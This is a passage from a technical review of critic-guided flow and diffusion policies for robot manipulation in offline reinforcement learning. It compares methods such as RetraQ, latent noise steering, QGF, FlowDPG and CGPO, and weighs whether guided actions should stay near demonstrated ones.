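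This bound helps stop the feedback through training targets. When Ball and colleagues combined old recordings with new experience, some of their critics diverged until they added layer normalisation. Yue and colleagues found that layer normalisation also prevented divergence in offline learning, even with only 1% of a dataset's transitions. In a smaller test with two simulated robots, *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that normalising the critic made training more stable and efficient.

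In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single normalisation layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network trained to convergence bounded at any distance from the data. Without such a layer, some datasets lead to unbounded outputs. In experiments with small networks, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the architecture, because, as they also show, a normalised network can have other weights that fit the data equally well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

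A bounded score can still have a misleading gradient. For example, tanh(a) never exceeds 1 but rises everywhere, so following its gradient would always increase a. When *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* repeated its search for the best-scoring actions with normalised critics, the average length of those actions fell only from 95% to 94% of the maximum on the Hopper dataset and did not change on the other three. Normalisation had limited how high the scores could go, but the highest-scoring actions were still near the edge of the allowed range.

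A toy regression in the same study helps explain this. The target was the distance from the centre of a square, and the training data covered only a disc around that centre. Normalisation greatly reduced the predictions outside the disc, but they were still too high relative to those inside. Multiplying the training targets by 100 lowered the outside predictions further relative to those inside, because the normalised network then distinguished more sharply between inputs in the two regions. The study's full method also trains the critic to give low scores to impossible actions, which deliberately shapes how it extrapolates.

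### A critic that is accurate at only one policy

A critic can be accurate at the policy that produced its data and still provide no useful direction for improving that policy. *Distributions as Actions* (He, Mahmood and White, 2025) shows this by plotting critics that score a whole distribution of actions. The policy outputs the distribution's parameters, such as a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the environment draws the action from that distribution. The critic predicts the expected return from the mean and standard deviation.

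He and colleagues tested a critic on a task with a single state and two separate reward peaks. They kept the policy fixed and trained the critic on the rewards of the policy's sampled actions. The critic's estimate was accurate at the policy's own mean and standard deviation but did not generalise to other values. Its surface did not show how to change the mean and standard deviation to increase the reward, although the sampled actions contained information about which ones worked.

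Interpolated Critic Learning trains the critic on action distributions between the policy's own and one that always chooses the sampled action. Suppose a policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 draws the action 0.4, which earns a reward of 1. A policy that always chose 0.4 would have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0. The method picks a random point between the two, such as a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and trains the critic to predict a reward of 1 there. Over many samples, distributions closer to successful actions receive higher targets than those closer to unsuccessful ones, so the critic's predictions increase towards better actions.

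These targets are biased because the policy halfway between would not draw the action 0.4 with the same probability as the original policy, and the method does not correct for this. In the single-state tasks, interpolation still improved the critic's surface early in training and gave clearer directions for changing the policy. Removing it generally reduced performance across He and colleagues' continuous, discrete and mixed control tasks.

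All of these tasks let the policy try different actions and receive different rewards, a contrast that successful demonstrations lack.

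## The case for keeping guided actions on the supported set

The data do not determine a critic's slope off the surface of recorded actions. Following the slope there seems especially risky in a precise task, where most changes to a successful movement make it fail. Demonstrations give much better evidence about which actions a competent operator takes than about this slope. On this view, a critic should guide a policy only towards actions that a model of the operator's behaviour would also produce.

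Liu and colleagues support this view with a guarantee that applies when the critic is exactly right about every action on a patch of the surface around the current action. In that case, a short enough step along the tangent part of the gradient, followed by a return to the surface, raises the true return unless the tangent part is zero. The full gradient has no such guarantee, however short the step. For example, u and v are again an insertion's speed and misalignment, with v = 0 in all the data. If the critic is u + 2v and the true return is u − 2v, a step of η(1, 2) along the critic gradient changes the true return by η(1 − 4) = −3η, while the tangent step η(1, 0) raises it by η.

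### How RetraQ finds the surface

There is no known formula for the surface of competent insertions, so RetraQ approximates it with a frozen copy of the proposal policy, which has learned to turn noisy actions into ones like those in its training data.

RetraQ multiplies a finished action a by 0.9, treats the result as a noisy action at time t = 0.9 (0.9 times a clean action plus 0.1 times noise) and estimates the clean action behind it in one long denoising step:

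R(a) = 0.9a + 0.1v(s, 0.9a, 0.9),

where v is the policy's velocity field. This amounts to treating a as a clean action blurred by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. With a perfectly trained policy, R(a) would be the average of all clean actions that could lie behind a, weighted by their probability. If a is slightly off the surface, this average is close to the nearest point on it.

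Suppose the operators' speed and misalignment are normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. R then multiplies each coordinate by d²/(d² + 0.11²), where d is that coordinate's standard deviation, so it keeps 99% of the speed and less than 1% of the misalignment.

The Jacobian J of this map describes how R(a) changes when a changes slightly. R(a) moves with the action when the action moves along the surface, but hardly changes when the action moves off it. Multiplying the critic gradient by J therefore keeps its tangent part and removes most of its normal part. In the example, J turns the gradient (1, 0.75) into about (0.99, 0.006).

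RetraQ computes the critic gradient g, filters it with J, takes a step of size η and applies R to the result:

a⁺ = R(a + ηJg).

The last application of R is necessary because surfaces can be curved. For example, a hand turning a lever has to follow an arc. If the arc has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, a tangent step of 0.4 from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.4), which is 1.08 from the centre. After 30 tangent steps without R, the hand would be 2.4 from the centre. Applying R after each step returns the hand to the arc.

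The approximation can fail where the policy has learned two different movements that lie close together. R may then return their average, which could be worse than either.

### A test with a known surface

Liu and colleagues tested these operations on an artificial problem with 16-dimensional actions, for which they knew both the surface and the true objective. They guided a policy's actions with a critic, retrained the policy on the results and repeated this 30 times. The original policy scored 0.39 on the true objective.

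| Update | Objective predicted by the critic | True objective | Distance from the surface (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 1.50 | −16.8 | 1.02 |
| Filter only | 0.68 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Full gradient, then R | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Filter, then R (RetraQ) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Without R, the critic predicted an improvement while the true objective fell. With R, the gap between prediction and truth was at most 0.07. With filtering alone, the median action still had a positive objective of 0.11, but a minority of very bad actions pulled the mean below zero. Applying R without the critic step lowered the objective to 0.29, so RetraQ's gain depended on the critic.

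Liu and colleagues wrote the critic in this problem as a formula rather than training a network. The study therefore shows that R protects against a critic that is wrong off the surface, but it does not show how wrong trained critics usually are.

The filter also weakens as actions gain dimensions. In separate tests on flat surfaces with up to 32 dimensions, it removed more than 90% of the normal part at all but the highest setting of t. With 512 dimensions, it removed only 3% to 16%. Liu and colleagues trained all the policies for the same number of steps, and the 512-dimensional one fitted its data worst, so longer training might help.

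However, the filter shares a weakness with the critic it is meant to correct. J depends on the slope of the velocity field, but training penalises errors only in the field's values. R uses only those values, so it may matter more than the filter for the plug-inserting robot, whose actions have 480 coordinates.

### Results on plug insertion

On that robot, RetraQ raised the success rate from 55.0% to 76.7% (33 to 46 successes in 60 trials) without changing the policy. A difference this large would be unlikely if guidance had no effect (p = 0.02). With a second critic, the rate was 73.3% (p = 0.06). Both critics had learned from 270 trials, including failures, so these results do not show what a critic trained only on demonstrations could do.

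The alternatives used neither R nor a filter when following the gradient. Shi and colleagues' method succeeded in 63.3% of trials with the first critic and 66.7% with the second, and 60 trials are too few to establish that RetraQ was better (p ≥ 0.16). Zhou and colleagues' method succeeded in 58.3% and 56.7%. Q-VGM, which takes several steps along the gradient and keeps the highest-scoring action, failed in all 60 trials with the first critic. This critic was linear in the action, so its score kept rising in one direction and Q-VGM always chose the action furthest in that direction. With the second critic, which was nonlinear, Q-VGM succeeded in 58.3% of trials.

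It is less clear how much of RetraQ's gain came from the critic. R alone moved the robot's actions by a median of 1.62 in the policy's normalised units, about 65 times the 0.025 that the critic contributed. R replaces each action with a more typical one, which might help with insertion even without the critic, but Liu and colleagues report no robot trials with R alone. They also matched the methods so that each moved actions by the same median distance. If this distance includes R's own shift, the other methods followed the critic much further than RetraQ did, which could partly explain their worse results.

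Repeating the update without new data made the policy worse. On three groups of simulated manipulation tasks, Liu and colleagues guided the policy's actions with a fixed critic and retrained the policy on the guided actions. After three rounds, success fell from 70% to 40%, from 69% to 50% and from 55% to 22%. Following the full gradient lowered success further, to 17%, 23% and 9%. But Shi and colleagues' method stayed within about five points of the original policy or improved on it, so staying near the surface was neither sufficient nor necessary for stability. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the guided actions were bad or the policy had learned them badly.

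Keeping actions on the surface also does not help if the critic's slope along the surface is wrong. In a simulated can-moving task, RetraQ ranked last of three methods when the critic had 588 training samples, and its best result, 57.5%, only matched the original policy's. It ranked first with 3,234 and 4,410 samples.

### Choosing the noise instead of changing the action

A flow policy always turns the same noise into the same action in a given state, so one can choose an action by choosing the noise. This method, called latent steering, never edits the action directly.

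*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called DSRL. A small second policy learns to pick the noise while the original policy stays frozen. One variant uses two critics. The first learns from recorded experience to score actions. The second scores noise by predicting the first critic's score for the resulting action. The small policy learns to pick noise that the second critic scores highly.

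Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a robot policy on ten human demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl, and it succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. After about 40 practice episodes with DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. A standard reinforcement learning method that started from the same demonstrations never succeeded. Ten demonstrations were thus enough to train a policy that could be steered, but DSRL learned through practice which noise to choose.

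DSRL can also work without practice if the recorded data are varied. In tests on ten simulated tasks with large datasets, it raised success from 0% to 88% on one manipulation task and from 0% to 53% on another, but success stayed at 0% on two others.

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that this kind of steering is naturally conservative, because a policy trained in the standard way maps any noise to an action like those in its data. Later work shows that whether this holds depends on the noise. Random noise with N coordinates almost always has a length close to √N, and for N = 480 the length typically varies by only about 3%. The policy is therefore trained almost entirely on noise from a thin shell, and noise of a different length is unlike its training input.

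In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive frozen policies are to the length of their noise by rescaling it. One large model, which generates video and actions together, failed when the noise was more than 5% longer or shorter than usual. Another still worked with noise at a tenth of its usual length. When they applied DSRL to the first model's video noise, it chose noise at 0.003 times the usual length, and the robot never succeeded. DSRL also often repeats the same noise at every time step of an action. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) points out that this differs from the independent noise used in training.

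*LoRN* keeps the length close to normal by mixing the chosen direction d with fresh random noise ε:

z = √(1 − k²) ε + k√N d,

where d has length 1 and k, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the steering. The average squared length of z is N for any k. On ten combinations of models and tasks, this raised success by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for DSRL. The gain may not all come from controlling the length, because Liu, Anwar and colleagues steered the video noise with their method and the action noise with DSRL.

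Another way to keep the noise familiar is to penalise the small policy for straying from the usual distribution. Xia and Sun (2026), in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let it draw each noise coordinate from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and penalise

½ Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²).

This is the KL divergence from the usual noise distribution, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Because a well-behaved flow is invertible, this divergence equals the one between the steered and original action distributions. With σᵢ = 1, shifting a single coordinate by 1 gives a divergence of 0.5, while shifting all 480 by 0.1 gives 2.4. When Xia and Sun made the penalty on this divergence too weak, the policy tended to drift away from the data and became less stable.

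The penalty depends on how probable an action is, not on how far it is from the current one. Latent steering can therefore switch the approach to a socket from the right side to the left, if both are common in the policy's data. RetraQ's short steps would tend to keep the same approach.

Steering works only if the policy's actions respond to the noise. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) found that a unit change in the noise moved the actions of one version of π0.5 by only about 0.001 per coordinate on average. *AWLS* (2026), which trains latent steering on demonstrations, reports that this sensitivity can fade late in behaviour cloning, after task performance has stopped improving. Longer training does not always cause the problem, since Wagenmaker and colleagues found almost no effect when they tripled its length in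 a simulated task. But they warn that a policy trained on very narrow data may leave too few options to choose from, a particular concern with a handful of consistent demonstrations.

### Requiring statistical evidence

A third approach allows guidance only when a statistical test supports it. *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies* (Sun and Cheng, 2026) trains a diffusion policy with two outputs. The background output learns from all recorded actions, while the "good" output learns only from the 20% to which a critic trained with IQL assigns the highest advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).

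At each denoising step, the two outputs predict different means, m_b and m_g, for the next noisy action. The policy draws that action x at random, with standard deviation σ, and computes how much better the good prediction fits it:

ℓ = (‖x − m_b‖² − ‖x − m_g‖²) / (2σ²).

For example, if m_b = 0, m_g = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, drawing x = 0.08 adds 0.3 to the evidence for the good output, and x = 0.02 subtracts 0.3. The policy starts near the background prediction and shifts towards the good one as the total evidence approaches a threshold. Sun and Cheng generate thousands of actions in advance and set the threshold so that the total exceeds it by chance in only a chosen fraction of cases, such as 1%.

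The test limits how often guidance switches on by chance, but not how often guidance does harm. It measures whether the action being generated resembles the high-advantage actions, as identified by the critic. With only one recorded action per state, the estimated advantage is mostly fitting error, so the top 20% of actions by advantage would be close to arbitrary.

Sun and Cheng compared this method with ordinary critic guidance on six datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. The method reduced the share of off-support actions on five of them, in one case from 13.1% to 1.1%, but it lowered the return on all six, by 7% to 75%. Adding a short step along the critic gradient gave the highest return on every dataset, although the share of off-support actions was then about the same as with ordinary guidance or higher. These datasets contain many mediocre actions for comparison, and the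 critic's gradient seems to have been useful even when it moved actions off the support.

Sun and Cheng also offer a theoretical argument for caution. If the critic's error is at most 0.02 on the support and 0.5 elsewhere, its average error is at most 0.025 when 1% of actions are off the support and 0.082 when 13% are. They use such bounds to derive a condition under which their method is guaranteed a higher true return than ordinary guidance. The condition requires the critic to score their method's actions higher than those from ordinary guidance. It will rarely hold, because ordinary guidance follows the gradient to raise that score.

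### Whose support?

The methods described so far keep actions close to what a policy learned to produce, but the critic may have been trained on a much narrower range of actions. For example, the policy may have learned to approach the socket from both sides, while the critic was trained only on approaches from the right. Moving the approach to the left then stays on the policy's surface, so RetraQ's filter keeps that part of the gradient and R accepts the result. But the critic's slope in that direction is as arbitrary as its slope off the surface. Latent steering has the same problem, and could make it worse because it can switch between distant approaches.

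The supporting arguments depend on the policy and the critic's data covering the same actions. Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the critic is right across a whole region of the policy's surface, but a critic trained on one action per state has data at only a single point. Wagenmaker and colleagues make their claim about caution for a policy and critic that learn from the same dataset.

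Defenders can reply that staying on the policy's surface still limits the damage. An approach from the left may be the wrong choice, but operators have carried it out successfully, so it is unlikely to drive the plug into the table. Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this when they retrained their robot's policy on guided actions that had moved far beyond the range of the critic's data. Q-VGM's policy repeatedly hit the table and never succeeded. The policy from Shi and colleagues' method was often misaligned and succeeded 28.3% of the time. RetraQ's policy succeeded 60.0% of the time, about the same as the original policy's 55.0%. The comparison probably overstates the protection, because all methods had to move actions by the same total distance and much of RetraQ's movement came from R rather than the critic.

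One could also check the critic's support separately. On the plug task, Liu and colleagues turned guidance on only when the robot's joints were close to a position in the critic's data. They also kept the critic's step to 0.025, well below the 0.3 standard deviation of the deliberate variations in its training data. Demonstrations with one action per state provide no such range for limiting the step.

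Training R on the same demonstrations as the critic would make their supports match. But R would then return something close to the one recorded action for each state, so guidance would be little more than behaviour cloning.

### Better actions outside the support

Another objection is that these methods cannot find good actions that the policy would never produce. If a slight tilt made insertion easier but every operator kept the plug straight, R would remove the tilt even when the critic correctly scored it higher. Gökmen and colleagues prove a similar limit for their method, which steers a policy during denoising. The method can make rare actions common, but it cannot produce an action to which the policy assigns zero probability.

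Many policies already produce the necessary actions but choose them too rarely. Gökmen and colleagues raised π0.5's success on a set of difficult simulated tasks from 5.3% to 20.6% without adding any new movements, although they gave the method the target's location instead of using a critic. Xia and Sun kept their flow policy frozen while the robot practised, and success on one simulated puzzle still rose from 11% to 99%. They suggest that the original data were varied enough to include what the robot needed, which may not be true of a few demonstrations. Liu and colleagues' robot also reached 100% success after an hour of practice, with R still based on the original policy.

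Advocates can also argue that excluding off-support actions loses little when the critic's training provides no information about them. But sometimes the critic's training provides more information about them than the policy's does. Liu and colleagues ran 135 trials in which they added random offsets to three of the robot's joints, moving them about four times as far from the reference movement as the policy's own variation did. Of these trials, 35% succeeded, compared with 29% of those with the policy's own movements. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the results don't suggest that the larger deviations were worse on average. A critic trained on such trials would learn about movements that R might pull back towards the policy's usual ones.

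## The case for following the gradient a short way past the data

Researchers who follow the critic's gradient past the data think restricting a policy to movements like those the operators demonstrated gives up too much. They point out that even if the critic's scores are inaccurate, a short enough step along its gradient raises the true return whenever that gradient points less than 90 degrees away from the direction in which the true return rises fastest.

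Let G be the true slope in that direction, c the cosine of the angle between it and the critic gradient, and K a limit on how fast the true slope changes. A step of length d along the critic gradient then changes the true return by at least

cGd − Kd²/2.

The guaranteed gain is positive for any step shorter than 2cG/K. A perfect gradient has c = 1. If c is 0.3, which means the gradient is about 73 degrees off the true direction, the safe step is 30% as long and the largest guaranteed gain is 9% as large. A mediocre gradient therefore still helps, but only over a short distance. If c is negative, any short enough step does harm.

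### Gradients against weighted cloning

The best-known evidence for this view predates most work on guiding flow policies. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) questioned the common belief that poor critics were the main obstacle in offline reinforcement learning. They trained a critic on a fixed dataset, then used three methods to turn it into a policy.

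Weighted cloning, which IQL normally uses, gives each recorded action a weight of exp(α(Q(s,a) − V(s))). Best-of-N chooses among a cloned policy's candidates. DDPG+BC trains the policy to maximise

Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a|s),

where μ(s) is the policy's average action and a is the recorded one. The Q term moves the policy along the critic gradient, while the log term clones the recorded action.

Park and colleagues varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately, in 15,488 training runs across eight simulated environments, to find which of the two limited performance. With weighted cloning, more data for the critic never helped much unless the policy also got more. With DDPG+BC, more critic data could help a great deal if the cloning term was weak enough.

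DDPG+BC matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. The exception was a task of rearranging objects from camera images, where it scored 20 and weighted cloning 23. These are some of the other results for critics trained with IQL (scores are comparable only within a row):

| Task | Source of the data | Weighted cloning | Best-of-N | DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
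| Walker | Exploration without a task | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Cheetah | Exploration without a task | 71 | 77 | 101 |
| Kitchen | Noisy expert | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| Ant maze | Noisy expert | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Walker | Partially trained policy | 73 | 68 | 81 |
| Hopper | Partially trained policy | 53 | 43 | 52 |

The gradient helped most on the exploratory data, which contain the most varied actions. This is what one would expect if a critic needs contrasting actions to learn a useful gradient, but the evidence is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in other ways.

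Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted cloning performs worse than DDPG+BC, and two of them matter for small sets of demonstrations. The actions it learns always lie within the convex hull of the recorded ones, whereas DDPG+BC can go slightly beyond it. Every weight is also positive, so training raises the probability of every recorded action, even the bad ones. If each state occurs only once, a flexible enough policy can memorise all the recorded state-action pairs, and the weights then make no difference. With twenty demonstrations, weighted cloning could easily turn into plain cloning. The third reason is that a few actions can dominate the training. With α = 1, an action with an advantage of 10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an advantage of 2.

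### Correcting the policy in unfamiliar states

Park and colleagues also measured policies' error relative to a near-optimal expert in three sets of states: those in the training data, held-out states from the same dataset, and the states the policy reached when it ran. They then trained the policies further by running them on six tasks. In many of the tasks, this training reduced the error only in the states the policy reached, and the error in those states also predicted performance best. Apparently, the policies had already learned about as much as they could in familiar states and were limited by their behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

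If so, a critic could help by correcting the policy while it runs. Park and colleagues tried two ways to do this without changing the critic. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) adds β∇ₐQ(s,a) to each action before executing it. Test-time training (TTT) keeps training the policy on a mixture of old and newly visited states, raising the critic's scores for its actions while penalising departures from the original policy. Across eight tasks, both methods often substantially outperformed the unmodified policy and best-of-N with 16 candidates.

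The step size β was 0.0003 in the kitchen, 0.03 for the hopper, 0.1 for the walker with data from a partially trained policy, 0.3 in the ant mazes and 1 on the exploratory data. Part of this range comes from differences in the scale of the critics' scores, but a value that works on one task is still little help in choosing one for another.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. The unmodified policies came from weighted cloning, the method that made the least use of the critic, so OPEX had more room to improve them than it would have had with DDPG+BC policies. The critic also has to extrapolate in unfamiliar states, with no guarantee that it does so better than the policy. Park and colleagues also recommended collecting data that cover more states, which is nearly the opposite of using a few clean, consistent demonstrations. In their experiments, datasets from experts with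 more random noise in their actions generally led to better policies, even though the actions themselves were worse.

### Where a flow policy should measure the gradient

OPEX changes a finished action. A flow policy allows guidance during denoising, and Zhou and colleagues found that this worked better than taking gradient steps on the finished action. Their method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), aims for a policy

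π(a|s) ∝ π̂(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

where π̂ is the cloned policy and β sets how strongly the result should resemble it. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the gradient of log π̂ plus ∇ₐQ/β. This suggests adding a critic gradient g to the velocity field at every denoising step of size δ:

x_next = x + δ(v(s,x,t) + g/β).

The velocity field keeps moving the action towards the data while the critic moves it towards higher scores. The critic was trained on finished actions, but x is still partly noise, so we have to decide where to evaluate g.

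Measuring the critic's slope at the noisy action x can mislead even if the critic is perfect. Suppose the true value of an action is −(a − 1)², so the best action is 1. At t = 0.2 the noisy action is 1.2 and its velocity is −1, so the estimated finished action is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The slope at 1.2 is −0.4, so guidance measured there would push the action down. But the estimated finished action is already too low, and the slope there is +1.2, which would push the action up. In a similar one-dimensional example with three clusters of actions, Zhou and colleagues found that guidance at the noisy action missed the best action at every strength they tried.

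A more principled method runs the remaining denoising steps, computes the gradient at the finished action and carries it back through all the steps to x. Each step multiplies the gradient by a matrix, so changes in its length compound. Ten steps that each lengthen the gradient by half make it about 58 times as long, while ten that each halve it leave about a thousandth of its length. Zhou and colleagues found that the direction of this method's gradient was very sensitive to tiny changes in the noisy action.

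QGF avoids both problems with two approximations. It estimates the finished action in one long step, â = x + (1 − t)v(s,x,t), and takes the critic's gradient there. It then treats any change to x as if it changed â by the same amount. Besides taking more computation, replacing the long step with the full denoising process made results worse, as did accounting for how â really depends on x. Zhou and colleagues suggest that full denoising ties the estimate too closely to the dataset's distribution, while the rough estimate lets guidance steer more freely among the dataset's clusters of actions.

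This seems to conflict with RetraQ. QGF leaves out the derivative of â with respect to x, the matrix that RetraQ uses (up to a constant factor, at t = 0.9) to filter out the off-surface part of the gradient. Two versions of QGF that kept a modified form of the matrix did about as well as the version without it. However, one mixed in only a tenth of the matrix and the other removed all its stretching and shrinking, and either change largely disables the filter. So the off-surface part of the gradient seems to have done little harm on these tasks. The critics learned from datasets of 100 million recorded steps, which probably determined their slopes far better than a few demonstrations would. RetraQ also uses the matrix only near the end of denoising, where it is better behaved.

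Zhou and colleagues' experiments also include a clear case of over-optimisation. Guidance at the noisy action produced actions with higher critic scores than any other method, including best-of-N, but the returns were poor. Judging by scores alone would therefore have favoured the worst place to measure the gradient. Of all the gradient methods they compared, it also produced the actions furthest from any in the dataset.

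*QPILOTS* (2026) also measures the gradient at an estimated finished action. It subtracts a penalty from the score when several critics disagree, and rescales the gradient to match the length of the velocity. After practice, it reached an average success rate of 90% on 50 simulated tasks. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) object that the one-step estimate ignores how the remaining denoising steps shape the action. They train a small network to predict the gradient carried back through all of those steps, and steady it by averaging each step's matrix over slightly perturbed actions. Using a critic that learned from the policy's own runs, they report results comparable to QGF's or better, so the instability of the full calculation can be managed.

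### Training the policy on guided actions

FlowDPG, the method of Shi and colleagues, uses the same one-step estimate during training, so the robot does not need a critic when it runs. It mixes a recorded action with noise, estimates the finished action â, and shifts it along the critic gradient g:

a* = â + α‖u‖ g/‖g‖.

Here u is the displacement from the noise to the recorded action, and α sets the relative size of the shift. The policy then learns to produce a mixture of a* and the recorded action, which keeps its movements feasible. Another training term reduces the error of â.

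Shi and colleagues tested this on two long tasks. In one, a two-armed robot opens an AirPods case, inserts both earbuds, closes the case and puts it down. The cloned policy completed 64% of 25 trials. FlowDPG completed 88% after training on demonstrations alone and 92% after practice. With 25 trials each, the improvement from 64% to 88% could be chance (p ≈ 0.1). But in a separate evaluation of 50 trials, FlowDPG succeeded in 86% before practice and 90% after. In the other task, a robot cooks scrambled eggs in 14 stages. Training on demonstrations alone raised the robot's score from 64.2% to 85.8% of the available points.

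The earbud results also support the claim that copying demonstrated actions limits a policy. Three methods that reweighted the demonstrations or conditioned the policy on the critic's scores inserted the right earbud in 65% to 72% of attempts. Plain cloning did about the same, at 69%, while FlowDPG reached 84% before practice. The reweighting methods did help the robot open the case, where it may mainly have needed to choose the better of several demonstrated movements.

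Shi and colleagues tested whether the critic's gradient was informative by running the cloned policy 50 times without guidance. For each action, they measured how closely its deviation from the policy's average action matched the direction of the critic's gradient, then compared this alignment with the robot's progress during the action. The rank correlation between alignment and progress was 0.36 for the earbuds and 0.28 for the eggs, on a scale where 1 means both measures put the actions in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The policy had never been optimised against the critic, so the correlation could not have come from actions that exploited the critic's errors.

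The egg figure comes from a robot that had no practice phase, so its critic had seen only demonstrations. This makes it perhaps the most direct evidence that such a critic's gradient can contain useful information about another policy's actions. But the correlation is weak, and squaring it suggests that alignment accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking of progress. The reward model that trained the critic also produced the progress estimates, so the test could not reveal errors that the two share.

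Shi and colleagues caution that the correlations support the gradient only in the region the cloned policy visits, and do not establish that it is reliable elsewhere. FlowDPG also raised the critic's score for the policy's actions from 32.8 to 37.7 on the earbuds and from 53.8 to 59.7 on the eggs, both above the scores of the demonstrated actions. They note that such gains could come from exploiting the critic's errors, so they rely on the success rates as evidence of improvement.

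Two ablations suggest that it matters where the gradient is measured and how far the policy follows it. Without the training term that keeps â accurate, its error levelled off about ten times higher and success on the earbud task fell from 92% to 80%. Using the raw gradient instead of a shift of controlled length lowered success to 76%, and making both changes lowered it to 72%. If these figures also come from 25 trials each, the single changes led to only three and four fewer successes, so the sizes of their effects are uncertain.

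Changing the reward had a larger effect. The reward model estimates which stage of the task the robot has reached and how far through that stage it is. The critic learns from the progress made during each action, a bonus for each new stage and a reward for final success. Success fell to 80% without the progress term and to 76% without the stage bonus. With only the final reward, it fell to 60%, slightly below plain cloning. The robot often put the case down without inserting the earbuds, because a closed case looks much the same with or without them inside.

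The controlled step length may have made this failure worse. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives every shift the same relative length, however small the gradient. If a critic is nearly flat because it has learned only that demonstrations succeed, its small accidental slopes have as much influence as meaningful ones.

### Guiding only the last denoising steps

The one-step estimate is least accurate early in denoising. Suppose an operator moves to −1 half the time and to 1 the other half. If the noisy action is 1 at t = 0.1, a perfectly trained policy's estimate of the finished action is 0.12, which is close to the average of the two movements and far from either. If the noisy action is 0.8 at t = 0.8, the estimate is 1 to many decimal places. Early guidance would therefore rely on the critic's gradient between the two movements, where the critic has no data.

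*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) proves a general version of this. Even with an exact critic, the one-step gradient has an error that depends on how nonlinear the reward is over the finished actions that are still possible. For a smooth reward, this error goes to zero as the noise does. Kim also found that, in an image generator, a single guided step at high noise improved the reward less than half as much as one at low noise.

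*Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CGPO, a method that avoids these early steps by guiding only the last ten of twenty denoising steps. CGPO also makes each guided step as long as an ordinary random denoising perturbation, so the critic mostly changes the step's direction. The guided actions become training targets for the policy, which then runs without guidance.

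On a simulated four-legged robot, guiding the last ten steps worked better than guiding the last five or the last fifteen. Five seem to have been too few for the critic to change much, while fifteen brought in unreliable early gradients, although performance fell only slightly. Performance fell substantially without guidance, and less when guidance was kept but the fixed step length was removed. On a real robot inserting a cylindrical peg, CGPO succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and a standard method in 13, which is too small a difference to show which method is better.

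Late guidance also has a drawback. The early steps largely determine the kind of movement the policy will make, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, so a critic that acts only at the end can refine that movement but hardly replace it. This may be an advantage for someone who trusts the critic only near the data.

### How far "near" reaches

All of these methods depend on staying near the data, but none provides a way to calculate how near. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, stronger guidance improved performance on most tasks up to a point that varied by task, then harmed it. The safe distance 2cG/K cannot be computed either, because c and G describe the true return, which the critic is supposed to estimate.

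Shi and colleagues found that FlowDPG increased the distance between the policy's actions and nearby demonstrations by about 1% on the earbuds and 2% on the eggs, so its gains came with only a slight move away from the data. This fits the argument for short steps, but it is weak evidence that the gradient leads to good actions that no demonstrator would have taken.

Engineers choose how strongly to follow the gradient by comparing the policy's performance at several settings. This is easy in simulation. On a real robot, it takes about 160 trials per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 55% to 70%. Running that many trials at several settings also produces several hundred recordings of the policy's own successes and failures, which might be better used to train the critic.

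### Whether demonstrations alone are enough

Most of the critics behind these results learned from much more than demonstrations. Park and colleagues' largest gains came from ten million steps of deliberate exploration. Ding and colleagues corrected their critic throughout training using the results of the policy's own attempts. Zhou and colleagues used 100 million steps, over 16,000 times as many as in twenty ten-second demonstrations.

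Zhou and colleagues also trained critics on a half or a quarter of the dataset while the policy still learned from all of it, and performance fell on some tasks. When they reduced the policy's data instead and kept the full critic, performance stayed about the same. A good critic could thus make up for a weaker policy, but the reverse was not always true. Using a critic trained on a few demonstrations to guide a policy with much broader training is the less favourable case, because the critic has less data than the policy.

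A rough calculation shows how demanding the condition on the angle becomes. Suppose the true return is equally steep in all 480 coordinates of an action. Suppose also that the critic's slope is correct in 19 directions, the most that twenty demonstrations can determine, and has the right size but a random sign in the other 461. The expected cosine between the critic's gradient and the true one is then 19/480, or about 0.04. A very short step along the critic's gradient would still raise the return about four times in five. But with a cosine of 0.04, the safe step would be only 4% as long as with a perfect gradient, and the largest guaranteed gain would be less than 0.2% as large.

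The real return probably depends on far fewer than 480 directions, and the cosine would be much higher if the demonstrations varied in those directions. But careful operators tend to vary what makes little difference, such as the arm's path through free space, and hold constant what decides success, such as the alignment of the plug.

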